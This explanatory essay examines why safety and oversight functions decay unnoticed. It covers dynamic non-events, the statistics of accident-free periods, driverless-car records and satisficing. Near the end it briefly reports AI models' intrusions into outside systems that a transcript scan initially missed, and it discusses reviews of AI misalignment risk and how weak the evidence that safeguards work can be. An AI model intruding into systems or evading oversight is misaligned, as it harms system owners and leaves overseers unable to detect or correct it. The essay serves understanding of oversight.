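# Why safety and oversight functions decay when their failures are invisible

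## Safety work whose success cannot be seen

A safety function is any set of people, rules or tools whose job is to prevent or catch harm. Examples include review teams, monitors, inspections, audits, and oversight functions such as a board committee that watches over a laboratory. Many of these functions can stop working without visible effect, because no harm occurs while they work well and none may occur for a long time after they stop. Engineers, psychologists and organizational researchers have asked for decades why such functions tend to weaken, how anyone would notice, and what keeps them working.

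In an invented example, a team of ten people reviews records, such as a hospital's drug orders, a bank's trades or an AI system's logs, for one kind of serious problem. Such a problem arrives on average once in five years. At full strength the team stops 95% of them, so on average one gets past it every hundred years. In any given period, the team either works or does not, and a problem either arrives or does not, which gives four combinations.

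| | A serious problem arrives | No serious problem arrives |
|---|---|---|
| The team works | The team stops it; outsiders see no harm | Outsiders see no harm |
| The team does not work | Harm follows | Outsiders see no harm |

Three of the four cells in the table look the same from outside. The table simplifies a little. Even a team at full strength misses one problem in twenty, so a disaster does not prove that the reviewers had stopped working. The top left cell also looks different from inside, because the reviewers know they caught something and can tell their managers. But a catch happens only about once in five years, so a manager who holds the post for three years will more likely than not leave without hearing of one. At this rate, a quiet period is only very weak evidence about whether the team is working.

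### The dynamic non-event

Safety work whose success cannot be seen is usually called a "dynamic non-event", a term from the organizational psychologist Karl Weick's *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* (1987). Weick used it to describe reliability as constant adjustment that results in nothing happening. Haavik, Antonsen and colleagues explain in *HRO and RE* (2019) that "dynamic" refers to the work, in which people keep problems under control by making one change to compensate for another, while "non-event" refers to the outcome, which draws no attention because it is the same every day.

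Weick's favourite illustration was the control room of a nuclear power plant. In *Sense and Reliability*, an interview with Coutu (2003), he described operators who notice when an automatic system responds oddly, or who see that a procedure does not fit the situation and switch to another. Their small corrections keep the shift uneventful. He said they are "preoccupied with something they seldom see", and he thought the danger began when an operator found the job boring and stopped making those corrections.

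The psychologist James Reason wrote in *Achieving a safe culture* (1998) that "if people see nothing, they presume that nothing is happening", and that they also presume nothing will happen as long as they carry on as before. A steady result can depend on a great deal of varying effort, but people who see only the result have no reason to expect it to change when the effort stops. A manager looking at the review team, for example, sees the cost of ten salaries and an incident log with no entries.

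Reason supports the point with case histories. Shortly before Barings Bank collapsed, its London managers noticed that tens of millions of pounds were unaccounted for in the Singapore office's dealings. The group treasurer later conceded that balancing the books should have come first, but said there was always something more pressing. Cases like this one show how the presumption works but not how common it is, because Reason chose them from disasters, which leaves out organizations that stayed wary through the calm years.

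### The dispute over the definition

Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, objected to Weick's description of safety as a dynamic non-event because nobody can count, or even notice, a thing that has not happened. *Is safety a subject for science?* (Hollnagel, 2014) argues that safety should mean what happens when safety is present, whereas the conventional definition describes what happens when it is absent. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) observes of health care that an organization that measures safety by its accidents has "nothing to measure" once it has none. It then struggles to show that its efforts worked or to argue for continued resources. Hollnagel and his colleagues propose studying what goes right. If one operation in 10,000 fails, 9,999 succeed, and Hollnagel would treat each success as an event, which makes safety a dynamic event that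 people can count if they make the effort.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks that defining safety by what goes right is worse than the problem it is meant to solve. In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) objects that almost anything can "go right", since a chemical plant can meet its daily quota while it poisons the surrounding land. She defines safety as freedom from losses that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, and she focuses safety work on hazards, the system states that can lead to those losses. In her view, a run of successes mostly teaches overconfidence. People believe that risk has fallen because no loss has occurred, when it is unchanged or has risen because they now take less care. She also distinguishes reliability from safety, because a gun that fires every time is equally reliable in an empty desert and in a crowded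 mall but is less safe in the mall.

Part of this dispute is about terminology, and it has made little progress. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, describes a debate with hardly any willing opponents and suggests that what counts as visible depends on method. Sociologists of work have long observed work that managers never notice, and safety researchers could borrow their techniques. Few companies seem to have tried them. Surfing Complexity's *The normal work of creating reliability* (2026) says its writer knew of no reliability group at any technology company that spends time on what happens during apparently uneventful periods.

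But counting successes helps the review team less than Hollnagel hopes. Suppose the team clears 10,000 records in a year and none contains a serious problem. Ten people who approved every record without reading it would have produced the same 10,000 successes. Watching how the reviewers read would reveal more, but an observer would still need to know what a missed problem looks like. Haavik and colleagues argue more generally that nobody can recognize success without some notion of the failure it avoids. They add that success against one sort of failure may not protect against another. Just before the blow-out on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, for example, senior managers were aboard to celebrate its record on occupational accidents.

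Engineers who build automatic shutdown systems use a measure that avoids both difficulties. The standards body IEC (2022) calls it "safety integrity". It is high when a safety function has a low probability of failing when needed, and it can be assessed even if the function is never needed.

### Decay, silent failure, near miss and exposure

Decay is a fall over time in the chance that a safety function would stop a problem if one reached it. The review team's chance can fall from 95% to 50% during years in which no problem reaches it, and this is decay even though it has caused no harm yet. Exposure is the number of times a real problem has tested the function. In ten years the review team has an exposure of about two, however many records it reads.

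This decay ends in silent failure, where a safety function no longer works and nothing in daily operation shows it. Aircraft maintenance has long planned for such failures. *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* reduces scheduled maintenance to four kinds of task, one of which is to look for failures that have already occurred without the crew noticing. AVweb's *The Savvy Aviator #47* discusses parts such as a standby alternator. If it fails, the flight continues as normal, and the pilot finds out only when the main alternator fails too. In *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) explains that the longer a shutdown system stands idle, the more likely it is that an undetected fault has disabled it. The probability that the system will fail on demand keeps rising until somebody finds and repairs the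 fault.

Well-meaning people can bring about the same state. Reason recounts that between the early 1860s and the late 1880s, Britain fought no major power and steam had replaced sail, so Royal Navy officers needed work for idle crews. Ships competed to be the shiniest, and captains won promotion by it. Crews took the watertight doors off their hinges and filed and rubbed them until they gleamed but no longer kept out water. The doors still opened and shut normally, and they looked better than sound ones.

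A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of luck or a late catch. For example, a reviewer might find a serious problem only because she opened the wrong folder. Her team has then learned something about itself without suffering harm. Near misses are the main natural source of information in the quiet cells of the table, but they help only if someone collects them and looks for a pattern.

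### What can decay

The review team stops a problem only if someone reads the record, the reader recognizes the problem, and the team's objection halts the work. Whether someone reads the record depends on staffing and coverage. The team may shrink from ten people to seven, or keep all ten but lose access to a class of records. Recognizing the problem depends on attention and skill, and halting the work depends on authority. If the three steps succeed with probabilities of 98%, 98% and 99%, the team stops 95% of problems. If each probability falls to 85%, which few people would call a collapse, the team stops 61%.

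Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, NASA's safety program had most of these problems at once. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) titled its chapter on the subject "The Silent Safety Program" after noticing that no witness had mentioned the agency's safety staff in many hours of testimony. At headquarters, the chief engineer had overall responsibility for safety, reliability and quality assurance. Of his staff of 20, one person spent a quarter of his time on this work for the Shuttle and another spent a tenth. At the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the Shuttle's booster rockets, the safety work force shrank while the flight rate rose.

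A 1983 rule change also meant that project offices such as Marshall no longer had to report flight safety problems and trends to the managers of the whole Shuttle program. The Johnson Space Center in Houston had many safety engineers, but none knew Marshall's hardware well enough. At two centers, safety offices answered to the managers whose work they checked. Nobody thought to invite a safety engineer to the teleconference the night before the launch. NASA afterwards set up a safety office whose head reported directly to the agency's administrator.

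Attention failed in the plainest way. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the booster's segments, and hot gas had damaged a seal in one of these joints only once in the first nine flights. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last, more than half of the missions showed such damage. These were near misses, and in plain sight, but no one put the figures side by side. Marshall's own director of reliability and quality assurance told the Presidential Commission that, properly assembled, the data "just jumps off the page at you". (How people who did know of the damage came to accept it belongs to what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalization of deviance.)

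The investigators thought NASA had apparently reduced its safety effort because it believed "routine" flights needed less of it. NASA had declared the Shuttle operational after four test flights. This is an example of Reason's presumption in an official setting, though the finding may reflect hindsight, as verdicts reached after an accident often do. The claim that a healthy safety program might have prevented the disaster is plausible, but nobody can test it.

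### Three things that resemble decay

Some safety functions never worked. Congress created an outside safety advisory panel for NASA after the Apollo fire of 1967, and the panel began reviewing the Shuttle in 1971. The Presidential Commission found no indication that the panel had ever examined the details of the booster joint, so it had no earlier oversight of that joint to lose. The review team would be in the same position with any kind of problem that left no trace in the records it reads, and restoring the team to its original size would not help it find such problems.

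An open decision to cut safety work differs from decay because someone weighs the protection against its cost, accepts a lower level and says so. NASA's Crew Safety Panel, which met 24 times between 1974 and 1978, was meant to last only through design, development and flight testing, and it went out of existence in 1981. Even if that was a bad decision, it was planned and people could have argued with it. But open decisions and decay can be hard to tell apart. A subpanel absorbed the Crew Safety Panel without taking over its functions, and the reporting change of 1983 was also signed. The official who proposed that change later explained it as an attempt to streamline the system. Somebody can approve a new procedure without anybody choosing to have less safety, and in that case "decay" is still the better word.

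A safety function can also become inadequate without changing, because the hazard grows. Suppose a review team stops 95% of serious problems. If those problems start to arrive once a year instead of once every five years, the team will let one through every twenty years on average instead of every hundred, even though the reviewers are as good as before. Leveson makes a similar observation about medicine, where a treatment that doctors have delivered reliably for years can become unsafe because conditions around it have changed. In practice, growth often makes the review itself worse, since ten people with twice as many records must read faster or skip some. At Marshall, the number of flights to monitor rose while the number of people monitoring them fell.

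### Work whose results show

Unlike a safety team, a sales team is tested constantly, by every customer, and its failures show up in the month's figures. When Coca-Cola changed its recipe in 1985, it received as many as 8,000 angry letters a day, as Weick reminded Coutu, and it brought the old drink back within three months.

Safety work can be as visible as commercial work. Everyone can see what a fire brigade does, because fires are frequent and public. If a brigade loses half its engines, the neighbours see it arrive late. A city brigade may meet more real fires in a month than the review team's members will meet serious problems in their whole careers. The review team's work is hard to see because such problems are rare and the team stops them before anyone outside hears of them. Fire inspectors, who check wiring and exits, are in a similar position because they can never point to a building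 that would have burned without their work.

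## What a period without accidents shows

Managers often defend a safety function by its record. If nothing serious has happened for ten years, they argue, the checks must be working. Safety researchers distrust this argument. *Examining the asymptote in safety progress* (Dekker and Pitzer, 2015), a review of the literature on industries whose safety records had stopped improving, advises organizations not to treat past success as a guarantee and to stay wary of quiet periods. A lack of accidents is some evidence that a safety function works, but for a function like the review team it is almost none, as a short calculation shows.

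### How much a quiet year is worth

An observation is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. A ratio of 3 triples the odds that the hypothesis is true, while a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

Serious problems arrive 0.2 times a year on average. A review team working at full strength lets 5% of them through, which results in 0.01 accidents a year, while a team that stops nothing has 0.2 accidents a year. If accidents happen independently at a steady average rate of r per year, the chance of having none in t years is e^(−rt). The chance of a year without an accident is therefore about 99% if the team works and 82% if it stops nothing. The first probability is about 1.21 times the second, so someone who began with even odds should be about 55% confident that the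 team works after one year without an accident.

Over t years without an accident, the likelihood ratio in favor of a working team is e^(−0.01t) divided by e^(−0.2t), or e^(0.19t). The exponent, 0.19t, is the number of accidents that a working team would on average have prevented in that time. Each such accident multiplies the odds that the team is working by e, or about 2.7. In one year a working team would prevent about a fifth of an accident on average, so one year without accidents is weak evidence that the team is working.

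| What outsiders see | Visible accidents a year if the team works | Visible accidents a year if it does not | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the team works, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No accident in one year | 0.01 | 0.2 | 1.21 | 55% |
| No accident in ten years | 0.01 | 0.2 | 6.7 | 87% |
| No accident noticed in one year, when only a fifth come to light | 0.002 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 51% |
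| No accident in one month, when problems arrive 20 times a year | 1 | 20 | 4.9 | 83% |

The length of a period without accidents matters much less than how many serious problems the team could expect to face during it. One month without accidents for a team that faces 20 serious problems a year is stronger evidence of effective safety work than eight years without accidents for a team that faces one every five years.

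The 87% figure after ten years comes from comparing a working team with one that stops nothing, which is the easiest kind of failure to detect. But the team might instead have slipped from stopping 95% of problems to stopping half. Accidents would then happen 0.1 times a year, and ten years without one would raise the belief that the team is still at full strength from 50% to only about 71%. The result also depends on the starting belief. A sceptic who gave the team a 10% chance of working would still put that chance below 50% after ten years without an accident.

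An accident is much stronger evidence than a quiet year. It is twenty times as likely at any moment if the team has stopped working, so it divides the odds that the team still works by twenty. Restoring those odds would take about sixteen quiet years. An observer who had been 87% confident that the team worked would drop to about 25%, which still leaves a real possibility that the team is sound but was unlucky.

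### The rule of three

Some statisticians avoid stating a starting belief by asking how high the accident rate could be before a clean record would be surprising. If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance that it never happens is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 3/n. If p were any higher, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. This result is known as the rule of three, which gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n when no events occur in n trials.

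Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated it for surgeons in 1995 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, noting that colleagues were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths, or even no complications. A surgeon with 100 such operations and no deaths can rule out only a death rate above about 3%, which would still be high for a routine operation. Eypasch and his colleagues recommend the formula for series of more than 30 operations. At 30, it gives an upper limit of 10%, compared with an exact value of 9.5%.

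For a record measured in years, the same reasoning gives an upper limit of 3 divided by the number of years. Ten years without an accident therefore put the limit for the review team at 0.3 accidents a year. But problems arrive only 0.2 times a year, so this limit is higher than the accident rate would be with no team at all. By this standard, it takes fifteen years without an accident to rule out the possibility that the team does nothing, and 300 to show that accidents happen no more than once a century. Even a team at full strength would probably fail the longer test, because it would let through three problems in 300 years on average and would get through that period without an accident only one time in twenty.

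The limit of 0.3 also shows a weakness in the rule, because anyone who knows how often problems arrive knows that the true figure cannot be so high. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should include such knowledge in the calculation. It recommends being "candid" rather than "conservative", since a deliberately cautious limit can mislead when someone uses it in a further decision. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* raises a related problem with combining limits. If an engineer adds up the 95% upper limits for ten separate hazards, the total is far more pessimistic than a 95% limit on the combined risk, because all ten are very unlikely to be that bad at once. Comparing limits can also mislead, because a hazard with a short record gets a higher limit than one with a long record, even if both hazards are equally small.

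### The limits of testing

A very low failure rate takes much longer to demonstrate. Civil aviation regulators expect a flight-control system to fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion flight hours. To show this by the rule of three, a manufacturer would have to run the system for three billion hours without such a failure. A thousand copies running day and night would take more than 340 years. Ten years of nonstop running on one machine without a failure would show only that it fails less than about three times in 100,000 hours.

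Two papers from 1993 applied this kind of reasoning to software. In one, Butler and Finelli concluded that no feasible amount of testing could establish the reliability that life-critical programs need. They also rejected the alternative of building several programs separately, testing each to a modest standard and multiplying their small failure probabilities together. The multiplication is valid only if the programs fail independently, and showing that they hardly ever fail together takes as much testing as showing that a single program hardly ever fails.

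As a rough guide, Littlewood and Strigini proposed that a program that has run for t hours without failing has about an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. This follows if the observer starts by treating every possible failure rate as equally plausible. After t hours without failure, the observer's belief about the rate r has the density t·e^(−rt). The chance of another t hours without failure at that rate is e^(−rt), and averaging it over all possible rates gives exactly one half. Another standard starting assumption, which gives low rates more weight, puts the chance at about 71%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that starting assumptions meant to express no opinion can still lead to conflicting conclusions. Under either assumption here, a year without failure supports a forecast of about one more year but is too short to support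 a forecast of a century.

Engineers may still be able to build very reliable systems, but they have to demonstrate that reliability with evidence other than a period without accidents, such as the design, the analysis of how parts can fail, and tests that concentrate on dangerous situations instead of including them only if they happen to arise.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars had at first driven far too few miles for anyone to judge their safety, but they have now driven enough to judge it for some kinds of harm. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock calculated, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organization RAND, how many miles such cars would need to drive to show that they were safe. American traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. By the same calculation as the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95%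 confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

That was the easiest version of the task, because it assumed that nobody would die. To have a good chance of showing that cars with a death rate 20% below the human one were safer, a company would need about 11 billion miles, or some 500 years for the same hundred cars. If the improvement were only 5%, it would need 215 billion miles. Google's fleet, then 55 cars, had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" and would need other methods. But they also calculated that, because injuries are some seventy times as common as deaths, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars matched the human injury rate.

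Google's project became the company Waymo, and injuries did become countable first. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes a comparison over 7.1 million driverless miles that found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers have. By 56.7 million miles, researchers had enough crashes to divide them into eleven types. Insurance claims were also lower. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles were 92% below those of the general driving population.

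By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, about 200 times the distance in Google's early record. Over that distance, human drivers on similar streets would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or a death, while Waymo's cars had about three. Crashes with any reported injury were 82% below the human level. Differences this large are very hard to attribute to chance.

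Waymo counts its own crashes and has an obvious interest in the result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded American research body, provided an outside check. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports on 736 crashes of driverless and supervised automated cars and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They needed this step because companies had to report even trivial bumps, while human drivers leave many crashes unreported. They estimated that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes from 2021 to 2024 was 68% below that of human drivers. Their judgement of which crashes to count is subjective. The reduction is smaller than the one Waymo reports for injuries, but it covers milder crashes, so the two figures need not agree.

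Waymo acknowledges that its mileage is still too small for a separate test of fatal crashes and counts them together with serious injuries. At the national rate for 2013, human drivers would have killed about three people in 271.3 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the 275 million miles that the easiest RAND test requires. The national rate is also a poor match for city streets without freeways. Cars that avoid serious injuries so consistently probably avoid deaths as well, because many of the same collisions cause both, but this is an inference that nobody has yet confirmed by counting deaths.

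Many miles of driving would have been of little use without a known human crash rate, a legal duty to report crashes and a published count of miles. Teoh and his colleagues could calculate rates only for Waymo, because other companies publish little or nothing about how far their cars drive. The public sees some crash reports for those companies but cannot tell whether a fleet with few crashes is safe or rarely driven. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. This method covers every company but cannot show how often any of their cars crash.

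### Quiet for some other reason

Most safety functions have far less data than this, and their clean records may instead mean that no problem arrived. The calculation for the review team assumed that observers knew the arrival rate. Suppose a manager thinks it equally likely that problems arrive once in five years or once in fifty. After ten quiet years, the manager's belief that the team works rises from 50% to about 67%, well short of 87%, because the quiet years also support the view that problems are rare, which rises from 50% to about 63%.

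A real catch in the team's log shows that the team was working that day. If the log is complete and lists no catches, and no accident has happened, then no problem arrived in those ten years. That is equally likely whether or not the team works, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and a manager who hears this has learned nothing about the team. The 87% applies only to an outsider who does not know how many problems the team caught. An organization that wants to know more has to expose the team to problems, for example with a seeded test, in which someone plants a known problem among the records.

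A period may also pass without accidents because another layer stopped the problems. Suppose that a second check downstream stops nine in ten of the problems that the review team misses. Accidents then happen 0.001 times a year if the team works and 0.02 times if it does not. Ten quiet years now have a ratio of about 1.21, no better than one year without the second check. Adding a layer makes the whole system safer but makes each layer's record less informative, just as a working main alternator hides a failed standby. The remedy is to record what the second check catches, because each catch is a near miss for the review team. However, experiments suggest that people often take near misses as signs of success.

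### Harm that the record leaves out

Harm can also happen without anyone noticing. If reviewers are looking for fraud, data theft or a wrong drug dose that kills patients who were already ill, most of their failures may never be discovered. When outsiders notice one accident in five, a year with no known accidents raises a 50% belief that the review works to only 51%, and ten such years raise it to about 59%. Even a deliberate search can miss cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth intrusion into outside systems by the company's AI models, which its first scan of about 141,000 transcripts had missed.

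Sometimes people know about the harm and keep it out of the record. When companies award bonuses, contracts and promotions for low injury counts, workers and managers have a reason not to report injuries. Dekker and Pitzer cite a review by the US Government Accountability Office, in which experts suggested that rewards for low injury rates may discourage reporting, though the agency found little research on the question. They also cite a study of Finnish construction and manufacturing from 1977 to 1991, in which fewer reported incidents went with more deaths (a correlation of −0.82). Another study found that passengers had a higher risk of death on airlines that reported fewer incidents.

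These studies make it unsafe to assume that few reported incidents mean few hazards. If such patterns hold generally, a low incident count could be more probable in a badly run company than in a well-run one. The likelihood ratio would then be below 1, and each quiet year should make an observer more worried. The studies don't establish this, because a correlation cannot show that failing to report incidents led to the deaths, and changes in the kind of work or in the economy could move reported incidents and deaths in opposite directions.

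A complete safety record can still measure the wrong kind of harm. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. Dekker and Pitzer list BP among several companies that reported high levels of safety before a disaster, as measured by the absence of injuries and incidents. Injury rates mostly count falls, cuts and strains, which are common enough for a large employer to measure well. The risk of an explosion depends on other things, such as whether level gauges work, whether relief systems can cope with an overflow, and whether experienced engineers are there to notice problems. Before the explosion, BP had cut several thousand American jobs and outsourced refining technology work, and many experienced engineers had left.

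A campaign for handrails and safety boots can reduce injuries at a refinery without improving its safeguards against explosions. A low injury rate is then about as probable at a plant with failing safeguards as at a plant with good ones, so even many years of injury data would barely help the company tell which kind it has. With the driverless cars, by contrast, a crash that breaks a leg and a crash that kills often begin in the same way. Minor harm helps predict major harm only to the extent that they share causes. At a refinery, small leaks, false readings and pressure alarms would be a better guide to the risk of explosion than twisted ankles.

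Dekker and Pitzer's examples, including Texas City, show that a disaster can follow a good injury record, so a low injury rate does not prove that a plant will not blow up. The examples do not show how often this happens, because Dekker and Pitzer chose them from companies that had disasters, and many refineries with low injury rates never explode.

### Records that go out of date

All the figures for the review team assumed that its condition stayed the same throughout the quiet period, but it may have decayed. Suppose that the team starts in good order, has about a one in ten chance each year of silently ceasing to work, and is never repaired. After ten years without an accident, the chance that it still works is about 60%. After twenty it is about 52%, and it eventually levels off just under one half. The quiet record is still some evidence that the team works, since without it the figure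 after ten years would be 37%. But the evidence no longer accumulates, because a quiet year long ago shows only that the team probably worked then, and each year since has brought a new chance that it stopped.

The same difficulty affects even the best records. Waymo combines miles from many versions of its software and hardware because dividing them would leave too few for each version. Most of the miles are recent, so recent versions count for more, but a new release could still be worse than the average. Waymo therefore assesses each release before it goes on the road and later uses the crash record to check that process. Its cities also get no appreciable snow, so the 271.3 million miles provide almost no evidence about driving in snow.

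With AI models, the conditions can change from one version to the next. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assessed the danger from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. Its case rests partly on experience with earlier models, which suggests that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the newer ones, and partly on the judgment that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Anthropic lists among the limitations the possibility that abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

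In October, the evaluation group METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examined this argument. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe had indeed been low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal account. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

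If a model cannot cause a catastrophe, none will happen whether or not the safeguards work. The absence of a catastrophe is therefore almost no evidence about the safeguards (a likelihood ratio of about 1), just as ten years without a serious problem would be for the review team. Jurkovic and his colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher level of risk. To the extent that those methods would have produced a reassuring result even if the risk were higher, the result is weak evidence that the risk is low.

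Limited capability does keep risk low, but only while models remain limited. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) drew on much more non-public data and examined the danger that AI could speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low, but it also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

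## Satisficing: effort settles at the level that brings no complaint

In most decisions, people stop looking for something better once they have an option that is good enough. In 1955 the American social scientist Herbert Simon built a theory of decisions on this habit in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. He soon called the habit "satisficing", a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice". The theory helps explain why a manager might cut a review team after several quiet years without being lazy or reckless, and why a safety function can get worse for years without anyone stepping in.

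### Good enough

Economists had assumed that people know their available options, can rank every outcome, and calculate which option is best. Simon saw no evidence that people do this when a choice is at all complex. He proposed a simpler rule, in which people divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, consider options one at a time, and take the first satisfactory one. In his example, a homeowner regards $15,000 as an acceptable price for his house. Offers arrive one at a time, and he may have to answer each before seeing the next, so he sells to the first buyer who offers at least that much.

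Psychologists call the boundary between satisfactory and unsatisfactory results the aspiration level. Simon suggested, as a "vague principle", that it rises when people find satisfactory options easily and falls when they do not. An owner who wants $15,000 but gets no offer that high will eventually accept less. He could also keep his price and look harder for buyers. Simon thought more persistent people would rely more on searching widely and less on lowering their standard.

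Richard Cyert and James March applied these ideas to companies in 1963. In their theory, as Sinha, Bromiley and Joseph explain in *Aspiration Adaptation*, managers compare results with a target, or aspiration level, for each goal. If results fall short, managers search for improvements, starting where the shortfall occurred. If results meet the target, managers tend to leave things alone. March (1991) notes in *Exploration and exploitation* that targets start and stop the search in such theories, so much depends on how the targets change.

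### How the standard follows results

In the simplest version, the new standard is a weighted average of the old standard and the latest result:

A(new) = w × A(old) + (1 − w) × P

A(new) is the aspiration level for the coming period, A(old) is the level for the period that just ended, and P is the result in that period. The weight w is between 0 and 1. If w is close to 1, the aspiration level changes slowly, and if w is close to 0, it nearly equals the latest result. Cyert and March's full version adds a third term for the results of comparable organizations, and its three weights add up to one.

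Suppose a factory's managers accept 20 injuries a year, the factory has 30, and w is 0.7. The gap of ten should make the managers look for causes, but the new standard is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 30, or 23 injuries. If injuries stay at 30, the standard reaches about 28 after five years, so the managers see hardly any shortfall even though the factory is no safer.

The formula describes real targets only roughly. Sinha and colleagues tested it on 336 simulated battery companies run by teams of business students, who set their own sales targets each year. The estimated weights added up to 0.78 instead of one, and the weight on the old target was negative. Among teams with the same sales, those with higher old targets tended to set lower new ones. The simulation bankrupted teams that missed their targets badly or repeatedly, which may explain the teams' caution. Mezias, Chen and Murphy (2002) studied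 a real company in *Aspiration-Level Adaptation in an American Financial Services Organization* and found that the old target influenced the new one most, but the latest result also mattered. Both studies support the idea that standards respond to results, but the weights differ between settings.

### When the only result is "no incident"

A sales team that beats its target usually gets a higher one, until it falls short and its managers look for ways to sell more. A standard for accidents works differently because the number of accidents cannot fall below zero. Suppose that the review team's managers start by accepting one accident in ten years, or 0.1 a year, and that w is again 0.7. After one year without an accident the standard is 0.07, after two it is about 0.05, and it keeps approaching zero. The standard becomes almost as strict as possible, but the team still meets it in every year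 without an accident, whether it catches 95% of problems or none.

Comparison with other organizations rarely helps. If their review teams also face a serious problem only once in five years, most of them will report no accidents either, so the managers will see no reason to look more closely.

A cut then appears harmless. Suppose a department misses its budget target, so the manager looks for savings and removes one reviewer. The budget improves, and the year passes without an accident, as it very probably would have anyway. Levitt and March (1988) describe how organizations repeat routines that they associate with meeting a target. Here the routine is cutting the review team, and next year's budget discussion starts from nine people instead of ten.

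The pressure to reduce effort comes from other goals whose shortfalls people can see, such as the budget, and satisficing explains why nobody resists it. Effort can keep falling until someone complains, and that complaint may have little to do with how many problems the team catches. For example, five reviewers might still clear the queue on time by reading faster, while four would fall behind and other departments would complain about delays. The team would then settle at five, the fewest who can keep up with the queue.

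The same reasoning applies to a new team still learning its job. Winter (2000), in *The Satisficing Principle in Capability Learning*, proposed that an organization stops "overt" learning, the kind it visibly devotes attention and resources to, when the capability reaches the aspiration level. A team whose standard is "no incident" could reach that level almost at once. Its managers might end training and stop trying new search methods while the team catches only 60% of problems, because a quiet first year looks the same at 60% as at 95%.

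Learning can start again if something outside raises the aspiration level, and Winter discusses two possible causes, a crisis and a quality management program. An accident would reveal a shortfall, but under the formula its effect could be brief. With w at 0.7 and a previous standard of nearly zero, one accident moves the standard to 0.3 accidents a year. The next year without an accident beats that standard, and the reason to search disappears. Real managers probably remember a disaster for longer, as evidence from rocket launches suggests.

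### Five years of cuts

Suppose the review team loses one person at the start of each year for five years, and each loss lowers its catch rate by 8 percentage points. Problems still arrive at an average rate of 0.2 a year, so the accident rate is 0.2 times the share of problems the team misses.

| Year | Reviewers | Problems stopped | Accidents a year | Chance of no accident since the cuts began |
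|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cuts | 10 | 95% | 0.010 | |
| 1 | 9 | 87% | 0.026 | 97% |
| 2 | 8 | 79% | 0.042 | 93% |
| 3 | 7 | 71% | 0.058 | 88% |
| 4 | 6 | 63% | 0.074 | 82% |
| 5 | 5 | 55% | 0.090 | 75% |

By the fifth year, accidents are nine times as likely as before the cuts, happening about once in eleven years on average instead of once in a hundred. But the five yearly rates add up to only 0.29 expected accidents, so the chance of having none in those five years is e^(−0.29), or about 75%. A manager who makes the first three cuts and then changes jobs has an 88% chance of leaving without an accident.

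Everyone can see that five people have left, but managers want to know whether the departures matter. If they made no difference, the chance of five quiet years would have been about 95%. A manager who began with even odds that the departures were harmless should move only to about 56% after five quiet years. Managers would naturally feel much surer than that, because the team seems to have passed the same test five times in a row.

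The equal steps of 8 points are a simplification. In a real team, the first departures might do little harm if reviewers had been duplicating one another's work, and the fifth might do much more if only that reviewer understood some type of record. The accident count would be a poor measure of the harm in either case.

### Shirking, deliberate cuts and box-ticking

A shirker knowingly does less than the job requires and hides it, whereas a satisficing manager believes the team is meeting its standard and would show anyone the incident log. Closer supervision may stop shirking but do little about satisficing, because a supervisor who also judges the team by its accidents will reach the same conclusion as the manager. A higher standard would change the satisficing manager's behavior if it measured something the team could fail at.

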